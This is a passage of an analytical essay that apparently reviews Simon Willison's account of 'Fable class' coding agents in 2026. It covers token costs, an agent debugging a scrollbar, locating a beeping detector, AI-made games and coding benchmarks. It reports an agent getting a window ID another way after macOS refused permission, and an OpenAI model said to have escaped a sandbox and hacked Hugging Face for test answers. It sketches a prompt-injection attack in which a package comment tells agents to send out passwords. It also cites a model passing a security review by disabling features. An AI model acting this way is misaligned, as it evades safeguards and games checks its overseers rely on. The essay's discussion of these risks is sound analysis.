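| 5.9 billion new input tokens | $10 | $59,000 |
| 690 million output tokens | $50 | $34,500 |
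| 72 billion cached input tokens | $1 | $72,000 |
| Total | | $165,500 |

The largest cost was for rereading earlier text, even at a tenth of the normal input price. Sumner had promised an article about the rewrite by 9 May, so people at Anthropic had seen a model work this way at least a month before the public could try one.

### The scrollbar of 11 June

Two days after Fable's release, Willison was working on Datasette Agent, an assistant that answers questions about a user's data. An empty text box in it had an unwanted horizontal scrollbar. He gave Claude Code a screenshot and a one-line instruction to look at the dependencies, the other software his program relies on, to help work out why the scrollbar was there. Then he left to do something around the house (Willison, 2026, *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*).

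Fable started a copy of the application on Willison's computer, with made-up values for the required settings. It opened the page in Chrome through Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from code, and changed a system setting so that scrollbars would always show. It couldn't reproduce the bug in Chrome, or in Playwright's versions of Firefox and WebKit, the engine inside Safari. It then identified Safari as Willison's default browser.

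Next it wrote a test page with four copies of the text box, each styled slightly differently, so that seeing which copies had the scrollbar would point to the cause. To see the result, it needed a screenshot of the browser window. It tried to get the window's ID with a macOS scripting command, but the system refused permission. Fable then wrote a short Python program that searched all the windows on the computer for the one showing the test page. It passed that window's ID to the built-in macOS screenshot command.

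The faulty text box was inside a dialog that opens only when someone clicks or presses the "/" key. Willison could not tell how the model was doing either in Safari. He later found that it had edited the application's page templates, adding a few lines of JavaScript that simulated a press of "/" 1.2 seconds after the page opened.

Fable still had to compare the width of the box with the width of its contents, because a browser normally adds a horizontal scrollbar when the contents are wider. JavaScript on the page could read both widths but could not save them to a file, so Fable wrote a tiny web server, ran it on Willison's computer and made the page send its measurements there. The server saved them to a file that Fable could open.

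Then one of Anthropic's safeguards triggered, and Opus 4.8 took over. Willison did not know what had set it off, but a classifier may have mistaken the screenshots and the data-collecting server for spyware. Opus had the full record of the session and kept using the tools Fable had built. It soon found the cause and successfully tested a fix in the page. The fix was two lines of CSS, the language that controls how web pages look.

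The session would have cost about $12.11 at full price, though Willison's $100 monthly subscription covered it. The two models produced 68,606 output tokens, which would cost at most $3.43 at Fable's rate. Most of the cost was therefore for input, because the conversation was sent again at every step.

Twelve dollars is a lot for two lines of CSS, and an experienced web developer might have found them quickly with the browser's inspection tools. But Willison supplied only one screenshot and one sentence. The agent got past every obstacle without further help, at first while he was away and then while he watched. He wrote his account the same day, so it doesn't depend on hindsight as his account of November 2025 does.

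The session is weaker evidence about Fable in particular, because Opus 4.8, which Willison does not include in the class, finished the job once the tools existed. He did not report giving Opus 4.8 the same screenshot from the start, a test that would have shown how much of the inventiveness was new.

### What a hijacked agent could do

The session also alarmed Willison. A coding agent can do anything its user can do by typing commands, and Fable used some tricks that he suspected nobody had ever written down. These abilities would be just as useful to a thief, because an agent that can take a screenshot of any window and collect data through its own server can copy private messages as easily as it can record the width of a text box.

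An attacker could gain control of the agent through prompt injection. Willison had told Fable to read the code of other packages, and programmers often use packages written by strangers. One of those packages might contain a comment with instructions for any agent reading it to find the user's passwords and send them to the attacker. If the model mistakes the comment for part of its task, it will pursue the attacker's goal as persistently as it pursued the scrollbar. Willison thought Fable might be better than earlier models at spotting such instructions, but that it could do terrifying damage if it missed one. Ordinary permissions might not stop it. When macOS blocked one way of getting a window number, Fable got the number another way.

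The usual protection is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files an agent can open and which computers it can contact. Willison thinks running agents without one has always been a bad idea. He considers it the most likely cause of an AI equivalent of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which NASA lost a space shuttle and its crew after getting used to a known fault. He was still running Fable without a sandbox. A strict one would have prevented this work, because the bug had not appeared in Playwright's browsers and Fable needed the real Safari on his desktop.

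Models have since become harder to hijack. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, Cherny called it the company's most resistant model yet. He said attacks almost never succeeded when Claude Code's other defences were also switched on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, thought people were underrating this improvement. Greater resistance does not limit what an attacker could do after succeeding, which was Willison's main worry. Sandboxes can fail too. In July it also emerged that an internal OpenAI model had broken out of one and hacked into the AI site Hugging Face to get the answers to a test (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #179 Part 1*).

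### The beep in the box room

In the essay, Willison also gives a more recent example of what Fable class models can do. Something in a room full of boxes had started to beep. The beeps were too infrequent for him to find the source by listening, and he didn't want to open every box. He had Claude build a program to listen through two iPads, a phone and two laptops at once (Willison, 2026, *Locating the source of a mysterious beep with Claude*).

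The program relies on sound reaching a nearby microphone sooner than a distant one. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so if one device picks up the beep 1.2 milliseconds before another, the source is about 40 cm closer to the first. On a map, the points that fit that description form a curve called a hyperbola. A different pair of devices gives a different curve, and the source should be where the curves cross. Five devices give more curves than the program needs, which helps it reduce errors and reject impossible results, such as those caused by echoes.

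OpenSoundscape's software guide, *Acoustic localization*, explains that this works only if the devices are in known places and their recordings share the same clock. Willison's devices met neither condition. Clocks on household devices can easily disagree by 10 milliseconds, which would move the result by more than three metres.

The program uses a second sound to work around the clock problem. Each device keeps the last 60 seconds of audio and checks it for possible beeps. After a filter removes low-pitched sounds, a fast Fourier transform splits a short stretch of audio into its component frequencies. A beep shows up as a strong signal at nearly a single frequency, in this case 3,345 Hz, whereas most household noise is spread over many. When a device reports a beep, the server has one of the five devices play a short chirp, and every device uploads a recording that contains both sounds.

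The chirp gives all the recordings a common reference point. The program measures the gap between beep and chirp within each recording, so the time on the device's clock doesn't matter. Suppose the phone plays the chirp from 1 metre away from a laptop and 2 metres away from an iPad, and the gap is 2.04 milliseconds longer on the laptop's recording than on the iPad's. Sound travels 0.7 metres in that time. The chirp also had to travel 1 metre further to reach the iPad, so the source of the beep is 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 metres further from the iPad than from the laptop.

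This calculation depends on knowing where the devices are. Willison had asked in his first message whether they could find each other by playing sounds, and Claude found a method in a 2007 research paper. Two devices each play a sound and record both sounds, then each measures the gap between them on its own recording. The device that plays first hears the other's sound late, so its gap is longer than the actual time between the sounds being played. The extra time is how long sound takes to travel between the devices. The other device hears the first sound late, so its gap is too short by the same amount. The difference between the two gaps is therefore twice the travel time, and again the devices' clocks don't need to match. For devices 2 metres apart, the difference would be about 11.7 milliseconds.

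This did not work very well in Willison's box room. He asked for a "rough mode" in which he could drag the devices to about the right places on a map, and the program then adjusted their positions using the sounds. He also asked for a way to test the system by clapping in different parts of the room. He listened to the recordings and confirmed which ones contained the mystery beep. The program narrowed the source down to about 40 cm, and he dug through the boxes there and found an old carbon monoxide detector that needed new batteries.

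The work was also split between two models. Willison began on his phone with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote most of the system without running it. He had asked it to include a way to send new code to the devices while they were listening, because reloading the page on some of them would trigger another request for microphone access. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2, which he used on his laptop for the rest of the project. Fable could follow the live results and change the program as it ran, while Willison mostly sat beside the laptop, discussing progress and sometimes asking for a feature.

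Hackaday's *Tracking Down A Mystery Beep* said the important part of the project was that the agent could gather its own audio and use it to improve the program. This meant Willison did not have to make recordings and pass them on. In June, Fable had similarly built a way to see Safari, but this time Willison planned much of the access himself.

In the essay he summarizes this in one sentence about giving the models five microphones, and adds, "Give it a goal, give it the right tools, and watch it cook." That understates his own part. His first message proposed listening with several devices at once and specified a Python web application to coordinate them, and he supplied the rough positions when the automatic method failed. The scrollbar example fits his definition better, because he gave a goal and hardly any method.

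Another user reported a similar case in December. Tom's Hardware's *Car owner uses Claude AI to correctly diagnose car problem* describes a driver who recorded two minutes of a throbbing noise at 20 miles an hour and gave the recording to Opus 5.5. After 18 minutes of analysis, the model attributed the noise to a rear wheel bearing, and a mechanic confirmed the fault the next day. People rarely post about wrong diagnoses, so one success is weak evidence of how often this works. But the driver supplied only a recording and a question, and the model chose the method of analysis.

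### Which models belong to the class

In the essay, Willison lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as Fable class. He thinks of Opus 5.5 as "cheap Fable", and thinks Google's Gemini 4 Neon may also qualify. He does not mention Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, and he leaves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol off the list, although he praises its 3D modelling a few paragraphs later.

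The omission of Sol is odd, because on 12 July he had called it "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". He was explaining that Anthropic had again extended subscribers' access to Fable because OpenAI now had a serious rival to it. In November he wrote that GPT-6 Astra "got there for me too", which implies that OpenAI's earlier models had not. He may have thought less of Sol after using it for longer. Or he may have meant something different in July, before he published his definition, when he was probably comparing the models' general strength.

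His dates depend on whether Sol belongs to the class. If it does, two competing companies had such models on sale by mid-July, and "June/July" is a good name for the change. If it doesn't, Fable 5 was the only such model the public could use in those months, and nobody could use it for most of June. The remaining models on his list came later.

In September, the programmer Ball (2026) wrote in *Joy & Curiosity #99* that something was different about the later models Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. He had asked an agent to test an application from end to end, in any way it liked, and to prove that the application worked. Half an hour later he had a 47-second video of the agent clicking through everything it had built. Willison describes the same behaviour, which he first saw about three months earlier.

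Mowshowitz explains why someone might leave out Opus 5. He judged it about as capable as Fable for most real work, and sometimes slightly better, but "not Mythos class". He thought it was very good at well-defined parts of a job but weaker at directing the whole, so it sometimes needed a person or another model to keep it on track. He also thought it lacked the ability to string together a series of seemingly unrelated steps by itself. That ability mattered most for hacking, but he believed it carried over to other fields. Diagnosing a scrollbar problem with a test page, a screenshot program and a web server seems a fair example.

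He also noted that the two models used extra resources differently. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Opus 5 did better than Fable on small budgets but could get worse with too much time and money, while Fable did best on the largest budgets. On another benchmark, Opus 5 lost marks at high effort because it did things nobody had asked for. A model that solves problems by brute force should do better when it can try for longer, so this is closer to an objective test of Willison's class than anything in his essay, and Opus 5 does badly on it. But Mowshowitz did not share Willison's early view of Sol. When Opus 5 came out, he called Fable the only Mythos-class model available, even though Sol was already on sale.

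### The cost of persistence

A Fable class model can be expensive because each token costs more and the model may use a great many of them. On the day of Fable's release, Willison used $110.42 worth of tokens, more than his subscription cost for a month, but he paid nothing extra because Anthropic was still including the model in subscriptions. *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records that he thought he had got several days' work done in a few hours, though he also called the model slow and expensive.

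Drew Breunig argued that Fable's price changed how programmers work. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Breunig recalled that it used to feel silly to spend much time improving a harness or choosing what information to give a model, because a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less and cover up most of the problems. He called Fable "incredible", but said people began to think about which model to use for which work because Fable was so expensive and Opus and several competitors were good enough for most code.

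As an invented example, suppose a job costs $5 with Opus and $10 with Fable, and a failure costs another $30 of a programmer's time. If Opus succeeds on 80% of easy jobs and Fable on 95%, the average cost of an easy job, including failures, is $11.00 with Opus and $11.50 with Fable. If the success rates on hard jobs are 30% and 80%, a hard job costs an average of $26 with Opus and $16 with Fable. Someone who mostly has easy jobs would waste money by using Fable for everything, and needs a way to tell in advance which jobs are hard.

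Breunig was writing when Fable was at its most expensive. By November Anthropic had cut the price to $8 and $40 per million tokens for Fable 5.2, which made it less urgent to sort work between models. Even so, Anthropic was now advising customers to use Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, agreed that most users would see no appreciable difference between the two models on ordinary work, and recommended Fable for long, complex or difficult jobs.

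## September and October 2026: 3D modelling and games worth playing

Claude Opus 5.5 also changed Willison's mind about generated games. His essay dates both this change and the improvement in 3D modelling to September and October 2026. His posts from the time, however, show that 3D modelling improved over several months, while his opinion of the games changed overnight.

### How a text model makes a 3D scene

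A language model can make a 3D scene by writing a program that draws one. For Willison's games, that program is usually JavaScript using Three.js, a free library for 3D graphics in a web browser. The code describes a set of solid shapes, each with a size, a position and a surface, along with some lights and a camera. The browser breaks each shape into flat triangles and works out where each corner belongs on the screen. A corner that is x to the side of the camera's line of sight, y above it and d in front of the camera appears at

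(fx/d, fy/d),

where f depends on the camera's angle of view. An object twice as far away therefore looks half as big. The browser colours each triangle according to its surface and how directly it faces the lights. It redraws the picture many times a second, and the program creates motion by changing the positions in between.

In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) printed the code Fable wrote for a guard dog. The body is a sphere of radius 0.42, stretched to 1.5 times its length and flattened to 0.8 times its height, centred 0.55 above the ground. The head, snout, ears and eyes are smaller spheres, and the legs are cylinders. All these numbers have to fit together so that the body doesn't float above the legs. The tops of the legs are at a height of 0.34, while the underside of the body above the middle of each leg is at about 0.35, but the legs are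 just thick enough for their inner edges to reach the body.

The code makes the dog walk by setting each leg's angle to A sin φ or −A sin φ. The value of φ grows with time, and grows faster when the dog runs. The amplitude A also increases with speed, up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees). One front leg and the opposite back leg get the plus sign and the other two get the minus sign, so the legs move in diagonal pairs, like a trotting dog's.

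*Using Blender with coding agents on macOS* (Willison, 2026) explains how agents can also use Blender, a free program for 3D modelling and animation. The agent writes a Python script that builds the scene, and Blender runs it without opening a window. The result can be a picture or an editable Blender file. To make a film, the agent renders a series of pictures and joins them together. Willison asked GPT-6 Astra for a pelican riding a bicycle. His next prompts were "OK add a background and a lot of flair" and "OK make it a whole lot better". Blender can take longer to render each picture than a browser game can, so its light and shadows can be more realistic.

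An agent could instead assemble a scene from models that artists have already made. This is easier because the agent only has to place the objects, but the scene can contain only what somebody has modelled. For the raccoon game, Fable built the characters in code and got the images for the walls and ground from OpenAI's image generator.

Some other AI systems generate video directly, predicting each new frame from the earlier ones and, in interactive versions, from the player's controls. They can show hair or water that would be hard to build from spheres and cylinders. But they usually store no list of the objects in the scene, so a door may have changed when the player looks back at it, and nobody can correct its height by editing a number. The model also has to run throughout play, whereas a Three.js game needs no model once the code is written. That code can be very small. Opus 5.5 made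 Willison a Fabergé egg with a sea slug theme in a 77-kilobyte file.

### The raccoon games of August

In August 2022, Willison asked GPT-3 to describe a game about a team of raccoons who go on heists, and used an early image generator to draw a scene from it. On the fourth anniversary, he gave both results to Fable 5 in Claude Code and asked for a 3D browser game that worked on phones. He told the model to make it "fun, a little surprising" and not to ask him for design decisions.

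Fable wrote the game and opened it in a browser to take screenshots. The screenshots showed that the raccoon was invisible on narrow screens, so Fable fixed that. It tested the guard dog by moving the raccoon nearby and checking that the dog gave chase. While testing, Fable also found that an invisible part of the winning screen was blocking the button for the next level.

The game worked but was dull. The player runs around a yard collecting doughnuts and jewels while avoiding guards. Willison found it very easy, and once he had collected everything he had nothing to do until dawn. The other two raccoons in the team were only decoration. He thought the result was very impressive for one prompt but mediocre as a finished game. Fable had tested picking up loot, getting caught and moving on to the next night, but it listed no test in its summary of how long the player would have to wait.

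Two days later he gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol in its Ultra mode, which makes heavy use of sub-agents to split up the job. This took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at full price (Willison, 2026, *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*). The player now had to rescue two other raccoons from a museum and stack them up to steal a golden sardine. He called it a much better game, but every raccoon had a gigantic eyeball floating over its head. Codex had looked at screenshots while building the game but had not corrected this. Willison asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them, then told Codex to fix them.

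In his September talk, Willison said these games were fun for about a minute and 15 seconds. He said making one that keeps people coming back was still beyond him "and beyond any of the agents I've tried". Opus 5.5 had come out three days before the talk, so he had probably hardly tried it on games.

### Battle Drones

Willison had started Battle Drones with Fable 5 in July. He wanted a phone game like Command & Conquer, the 1995 strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time. He asked for a simple design with two armies of drones, and had the model ask him questions about it. The first version wasn't fun, and the second mainly had better pictures. In October he switched to Opus 5.5 and told it to "massively improve this game", with better graphics, new units and better balance. It produced five new maps and much more attractive vehicles, but he still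 got bored quickly.

Willison told someone over dinner that agents could only make things that looked like games, then decided to test that claim properly. His prompt was "This game isn't fun enough yet. Make it a LOT more fun." He ran it in Claude Code's Ultracode mode, in which a script directs many sub-agents at once. He started in the evening and had nothing to play until late the next morning. In the essay, he says Opus spent 12 hours testing new features and rebalancing the game.

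In the new version, each match began with a choice between a fast attack, a strong economy and air power. New objectives drew the armies into the middle of the map, and wrecked vehicles left behind scrap, the game's currency. Opus also added special weapons, an eight-mission campaign and music that intensified during fights. Willison called the results spectacular. He then asked for a 3D version, and Claude made one in another overnight run, building all the models in code.

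It's hard to tell what made the difference. Opus 5.5 had also produced the boring version just before, so the better model wasn't enough by itself. Willison then changed the prompt and gave the agent many more hours and sub-agents. He doesn't report giving Fable 5 the same game, prompt and mode. Fable failed to make the raccoon game fun in August, but it started from nothing, whereas Opus had a working game to improve.

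The map Willison calls definitely the most fun to play also draws heavily on his own ideas. He noticed that the computer-controlled armies rarely used infantry or the aircraft that carried them, so he proposed a map whose most valuable sites were on islands, where only infantry arriving by air could capture them. He asked Claude to research and criticise the plan before building it.

### How an agent tests a game

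An agent can measure how a strategy game plays by running it many times. In Battle Drones, ordinary programs can control both armies, each with its own style, such as attacking early or relying on aircraft. The agent records who won, how long each match took and who was ahead along the way. It then changes a rule or a unit's price and runs more matches.

It needs a lot of them. If one style wins a share p of n matches, chance alone typically moves the result by about

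√(p(1 − p)/n).

For two evenly matched styles, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points after 100 matches and 1.6 after 1,000. An agent therefore needs about 1,000 matches to tell a 53% win rate from an even one.

It also helps if the same starting point and commands always produce the same match, so that the agent can replay it. Claude had to write its own sine and cosine functions for Battle Drones because different browsers returned slightly different numbers, so replays drifted from the original matches.

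Claude's release notes for the "fun update" report 1,200 test matches. Before the update, 14% of matches had no winner after 25 minutes, and afterwards only 0.9% did. Comebacks also became more common. Sides that had trailed by 800 scrap or more accounted for 46% of wins, up from 24%. Both changes are far too large to be due to chance.

These numbers are related to fun, since stalemates are tedious and a player with no hope of recovering may as well quit. But if comebacks were too common, the early part of a match would hardly matter. Opus decided how many were enough, presumably drawing on what people have written about game design. Its choice of what to measure and what level to aim for was probably as important as the number of matches.

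The test players also don't get bored or find a crowded screen confusing. Willison found another gap himself. He had Claude add a two-player mode in which nearby devices communicated by sound, and it seemed to work well on his laptops, phones and tablets. But when he played it with his wife, Natalie, the high-pitched noises gave her a nasty headache, so he had Claude build an online version instead.

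In June, another developer, rjcorwin, described in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* leaving Fable 5 to work on a game overnight. Fable 5 tested the game by playing it, whereas Opus had "phoned in the playtest". But the cars were sideways, and a person still had to look at them at seven in the morning. rjcorwin considers automatic evaluation the unsolved engineering problem, because a game would need its own checks for whether the boat is in the water and the cars are on the road.

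An agent can pass a good check and still produce a bad result. Willison quotes a software team that asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review. The model switched off the insecure features, so nothing worked. Similarly, an agent told only to get rid of stalemates could do it by deciding the game with a coin toss after 25 minutes.

### The smaller games of late October

On 28 October, Willison wrote about three more games he had made with Opus 5.5. The smallest, Tree Appreciator, came from one prompt in the ordinary Claude chat. He asked for a game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees, and told the model to "think hard about how to make sure it is both fun and beautiful". Opus made a spot-the-difference game that he found relaxing and delightful, and he asked for no changes.

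Emberwick began as a fantasy village that the player could walk around. Willison asked for hills, tunnels and a cave with a sleeping troll, then told Claude to turn it into a game with a magic system, some twists and a plot that wasn't too clichéd. He had to play it repeatedly to find bugs, such as a character who had wandered off and couldn't take part in a quest. The finished story takes about 15 minutes to play. The ending moved him, which he found somewhat embarrassing because he had contributed little beyond the village and the troll.

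He also gave the opening prompts to GPT-6 Pro. Its game looked great, but he didn't think it played nearly as well. That supports his view that Opus 5.5 is better at game design, but the comparison was uneven. The finished Emberwick he links to is version 11, produced after he had found and reported its bugs, and he doesn't mention doing the same for GPT-6 Pro's game.

Opus 5.5 spent nearly two days in Ultracode mode, using many sub-agents, to build Quarter Sun Cove, a game about growing giant pumpkins. Willison told it to "surprise and delight the user frequently", and it added mischievous raccoons and an elephant seal who runs the pumpkin weigh-off. He thought the game was absurdly cute but less fun than Battle Drones, and he found its rules unconvincing.

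None of these projects took more than four hours of Willison's own time. He is one player judging games he commissioned, including one modelled on a favourite from 1995. There is a little evidence from other people. Several people at Foo Camp, a gathering for technologists, told him of similar experiences. The day after he released the code for Battle Drones, Gabriel Turpin published a version set in a steampunk France of the 1900s, so Turpin presumably thought the game was worth building on. Figures for how many strangers played it and came back would be better evidence, but Willison doesn't give any.

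### When the change happened

In the essay, Willison writes that models became really good at 3D modelling over "just the past four months", or since late July. He says he first noticed it with Fable 5, and he lists GPT-5.6 Sol, which he was using by August, among the models that took it further. *Exploring blender-mcp* (Hegde, 2026) had already described, on 1 May, how to connect small models on a home computer to Blender. By 5 September, more than two weeks before Opus 5.5 came out, Willison was writing that the best models had become really good at using Blender. Most of the 3D improvement he describes therefore came before late September.

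People had also made playable games with earlier models. By June, tgvashworth had used Opus 4.6 to recreate Robot Battle in a web browser, as described in *How I rebuilt a game from my childhood using Claude as my engineering team*. But the game's design already existed, so Claude didn't have to work out what would make it fun. Another developer tried to make a metroidvania, a game in which new abilities open up new areas, and described the result in *Post-mortem of my failed attempt to vibe-code a metroidvania game*, posted on the Godot game engine's forum by the end of May. The developer reports that repeated prompts failed to fix the enemies and combat, and often made them worse. Neither case contradicts what Willison believed in August.

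He changed his own mind in the first half of October. A recorded Battle Drones match from 14 October uses a feature he added six versions after the fun update. He first called this "the October inflection point", and may have added September in the essay because Opus 5.5 came out that month.

Willison had credited models from two companies in November 2025, but this time his claim about fun was about a single model. On 28 October he thought GPT-6 Astra "isn't *quite* there yet" as a game designer, though he expected OpenAI to catch up by the end of the year.

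### Benchmarks and the link to robots

LLM Skirmish, a benchmark from early 2026, tests a related skill. Each model writes a program to command an army in a real-time strategy game, and the programs fight one another. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 85 wins and 15 losses, ahead of GPT-5.2. Writing programs that play well is useful for automatic playtesting, because opponents that play badly give misleading figures about balance. But the result can't confirm the change Willison describes in October, because the benchmark doesn't require models to design a game or build 3D objects, and the leading models in it are about a year old.

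Willison points out that a robot controlled by a language model with vision would need to understand 3D space. He wonders whether AI companies were working on that and got better 3D modelling as a side effect, or the other way round, but says he doesn't know. He also raised the subject on a podcast, in a segment he lists as "Maybe robots don't need world models". The models, which he says know the Three.js library inside out, may instead have improved at using it simply because they improved at programming.

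Making a scene in code is also easier in one important way than understanding a real one, because the model sets every position and size itself. A robot has to work these out from camera images and then handle objects that slip or bend. The giant eyeballs suggest that a model can be much better at the first task than the second. Sol built a working museum heist but failed to correct a sphere about four times the size of a raccoon's body, which was visible in its screenshots. Evidence for a link with robotics would have to show that the same models also improved at judging distances from photographs or controlling a robot arm, and Willison offers none.

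### The dispute in the games industry

Many players dislike AI-generated art, music, writing or code, and Willison's games contain all four. He calls this "four times as insulting" and says he respects the objection, though he doesn't strongly share it. In October he linked to an IGN article about players who wanted the online shop Steam to add a filter for games made with AI. They complained that Steam's festival of game demos, Steam Next Fest, was full of "slop". Games made in an afternoon could easily crowd out ones that take years to make.

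Willison writes that he feels guilty about making something this good in a field where he has so little experience, and he won't enter his games in traditional competitions. But he likes the idea of many more people being able to make games, and he most wants to see games that nobody would have made otherwise. One candidate is Spawn, an online game whose players change its world by writing prompts. Willison asked for a castle and a dragon, then flew around the castle on the dragon.

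Willison says independent developers are in a "full-blown culture war" over AI-assisted programming. As evidence he links to a Kotaku article about AI disclosure, the game Big Walk and the Independent Games Festival awards. Disclosure is hard to define for code. If a label covers any use of a coding agent, it could soon apply to most new games and be of little use to players. If it covers only AI-generated pictures, music and writing, a developer might argue that the 3D models in Battle Drones are exempt because they are code.

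The essay also says that "a lot of people" are calling Grand Theft Auto VI the last blockbuster from before generative AI. Willison links to a report of a remark by one person, a former chief executive of the game's publisher, Take-Two. Blockbusters had already used generative AI. Sorceress' *Will AI Take Over Game Development?* (2026) notes that Activision disclosed using it in Call of Duty: Black Ops 6 in February 2025, and that Steam clarified its disclosure form in January 2026.

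Sorceress sells AI tools to game developers, so it has a reason to exaggerate what they can do. Yet in May it judged that AI had taken over much of the work of making assets and routine code, but clearly not level design, pacing or final polish. The fun update to Battle Drones is evidence that Opus 5.5 can do some of that remaining work in a small game. Emberwick's story lasts about 15 minutes, so it shows little about whether a model could pace a 50-hour blockbuster.

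## Whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a fourth inflection point

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, fifteen days before Willison's essay. Willison writes that the model's taste almost exactly matches his own, and that he has used it on difficult problems he had been thinking about, or putting off, for several years. As evidence, he lists three new alphas (early test versions) of Datasette and five releases of LLM, his command-line tool, all from "the last three weeks", which is longer than the model had been out. The first of the three alphas, 1.0a42, is dated 8 November, so he made it with older models unless he had early access, which he doesn't mention.

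His criterion for a fourth inflection point is that Fable can build any software a person can "imagine and then clearly describe", which he admits is a wild thing to say. The claim is also hard to disprove, because anyone can blame a failure on an unclear description.

### What Willison built in November

The fullest account of this work concerns Datasette 1.0a43, released on 15 November. Willison (2026) wrote that he had relied heavily on Fable 5.2 to finish items on his list for version 1.0, which was now 53% complete. The largest item was streaming, which reads and sends a table's rows in batches. A server that gathers every row before sending any can run out of memory on a large table. Datasette's spreadsheet exports now use a streaming system that plugins for other formats can also use.

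Willison was most excited by a tiny change that animates the move between pages in Datasette. Datasette loads a new page whenever someone filters a table, and the browser normally discards the old page before drawing the new one. Willison added a short CSS rule, `navigation: auto`, that makes the browser keep a picture of the old page and fade from it to the new one. He also named two parts of the page, the table and the panel that counts the values in it. When the browser finds the same name on both pages, it moves and resizes that part from its old position to its new one. The animation is off for people who have set their computer to reduce motion.

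This takes about a dozen lines of code. The hard part is knowing that browsers can do it and deciding to add it to Datasette, and Willison doesn't say whether that idea was his or Fable's.

The same release fixed two security faults. One exposed the text of other people's private queries, and the other let users download certain databases they had no permission to see. The second fault also affected the older stable version of Datasette, so the September audit had presumably missed it. Willison (2026), in *Datasette 1.0a39 and 0.65.4 security releases*, describes running that audit with Alex Garcia, using Fable 5.1 and two OpenAI models. Agents were therefore already doing serious work on Datasette two months before Fable 5.2.

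Some of the LLM releases were fixes too. Version 0.37 added a command for connecting to other companies' models, and a later release fixed two ways LLM could send a user's OpenAI key to one of those companies. Judging by their version numbers, three of the five releases were small follow-ups to 0.37.

The new plugins are better evidence for his criterion. He built most of a mapping plugin with one prompt, which told Fable to study two of his older plugins and a demonstration page, combine their features and "be creative". Fable added small previews of the shapes in a table, and the plugin loads the full maps only as the reader scrolls to them. *Release* (Willison, 2026) announced a charting plugin he had been thinking about for over a year. Fable built the prototype on a Sunday, and he published the plugin the next day. It suggests suitable charts for a table and draws them from all the rows.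 But when Willison had Opus 5.5 write an add-on for it, Opus found several awkward points in the design, and he had to release another version.

In both cases he could describe what he wanted unusually well. He could point to his own working code for the map, and he'd had a year to think about the charts.

Version numbers and dates from the essay and the Datasette website show how quickly the alphas came out.

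| Period in 2026 | New alphas | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 16 September | 9 | 12 days |
| 16 September to 8 November | 2 | 26 days |
| 8 November to 3 December | 5 | 5 days |

The pace clearly increased, but the model may not be the only reason. The slow period includes the weeks when Willison was making games. Between 29 May and 11 June, he went from 1.0a31 to 1.0a33, averaging under a week per alpha. Fable 5 was available for only the last two days of that period.

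### Saltline

On the day Fable 5.2 came out, Felix Rieseberg, a developer at Anthropic, published Saltline, a browser game the model had made from a single prompt. According to Znews' *AI tạo ra tựa game này chỉ với một câu lệnh*, he asked for a first-person shooter with only one small level but graphics that could compete with those of big-budget games. The player fights drones and robot dogs in a rainy container port, disables three relay stations and escapes by boat.

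Rieseberg supplied no models, pictures or sounds. ASCII.jp (2026) explains that the code generates them all, including the ridges on the containers, which follow a mathematical wave. The game is one file of about 1.4 megabytes, and Root.cz found that the only other things it loads are the Three.js library and some fonts.

The job took 8 hours and would have cost a customer about $550. Rieseberg reported 2.7 million output tokens and 445 million input tokens, most of them cached. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the output would cost $108. The remaining $440 or so would be consistent with about a tenth of the input being new, at $8 per million tokens, and the rest being cached, at $0.20. At Fable 5's July prices, the same tokens would have cost nearly $1,000, mainly because cached input was five times as expensive.

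After the prompt produced Saltline, Rieseberg spent about two more hours adjusting the weapon models, the sound and how the game progresses. Most people play this adjusted version, though he left the original online for comparison. His changes mostly affect how the game feels to play, which is where Willison thought Opus 5.5 had made its breakthrough a month earlier. Rieseberg also works for the company that sells the model, and he chose both the task and the result to publish. Saltline shows that Fable 5.2 can produce such a game once, but not how likely a customer who spends $550 is to get a similar result.

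### FrontierCode 2.0 and the maintainer's verdict

Willison and Rieseberg each judged work they had asked for. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, applies a stricter standard by judging whether the person who maintains a project would merge the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets the code, a short description of the change and the project's rules for testing and style. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that the agent works alone in a container, so nobody corrects it along the way.

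Hidden tests check whether the change works and whether it has broken anything. The grading software also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on the faulty code hasn't detected the fault. Other checks limit how much the agent may change, and a language model reviews code quality against the maintainer's written criteria.

The maintainer marks some requirements as blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of all the points.

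In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the other lines would still print to the screen, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on 27 October, with 43% more blockers per task. Many of the additions test thoroughness. For instance, if the request mentions a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

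Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. This score is the share of attempts that pass every blocker multiplied by the average score of the passing attempts, so it is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Because no attempt can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable's attempts must have passed. If the passing attempts averaged 85%, about 58% of all attempts would have passed.

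The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers usually apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because the review found subtle faults in the original.

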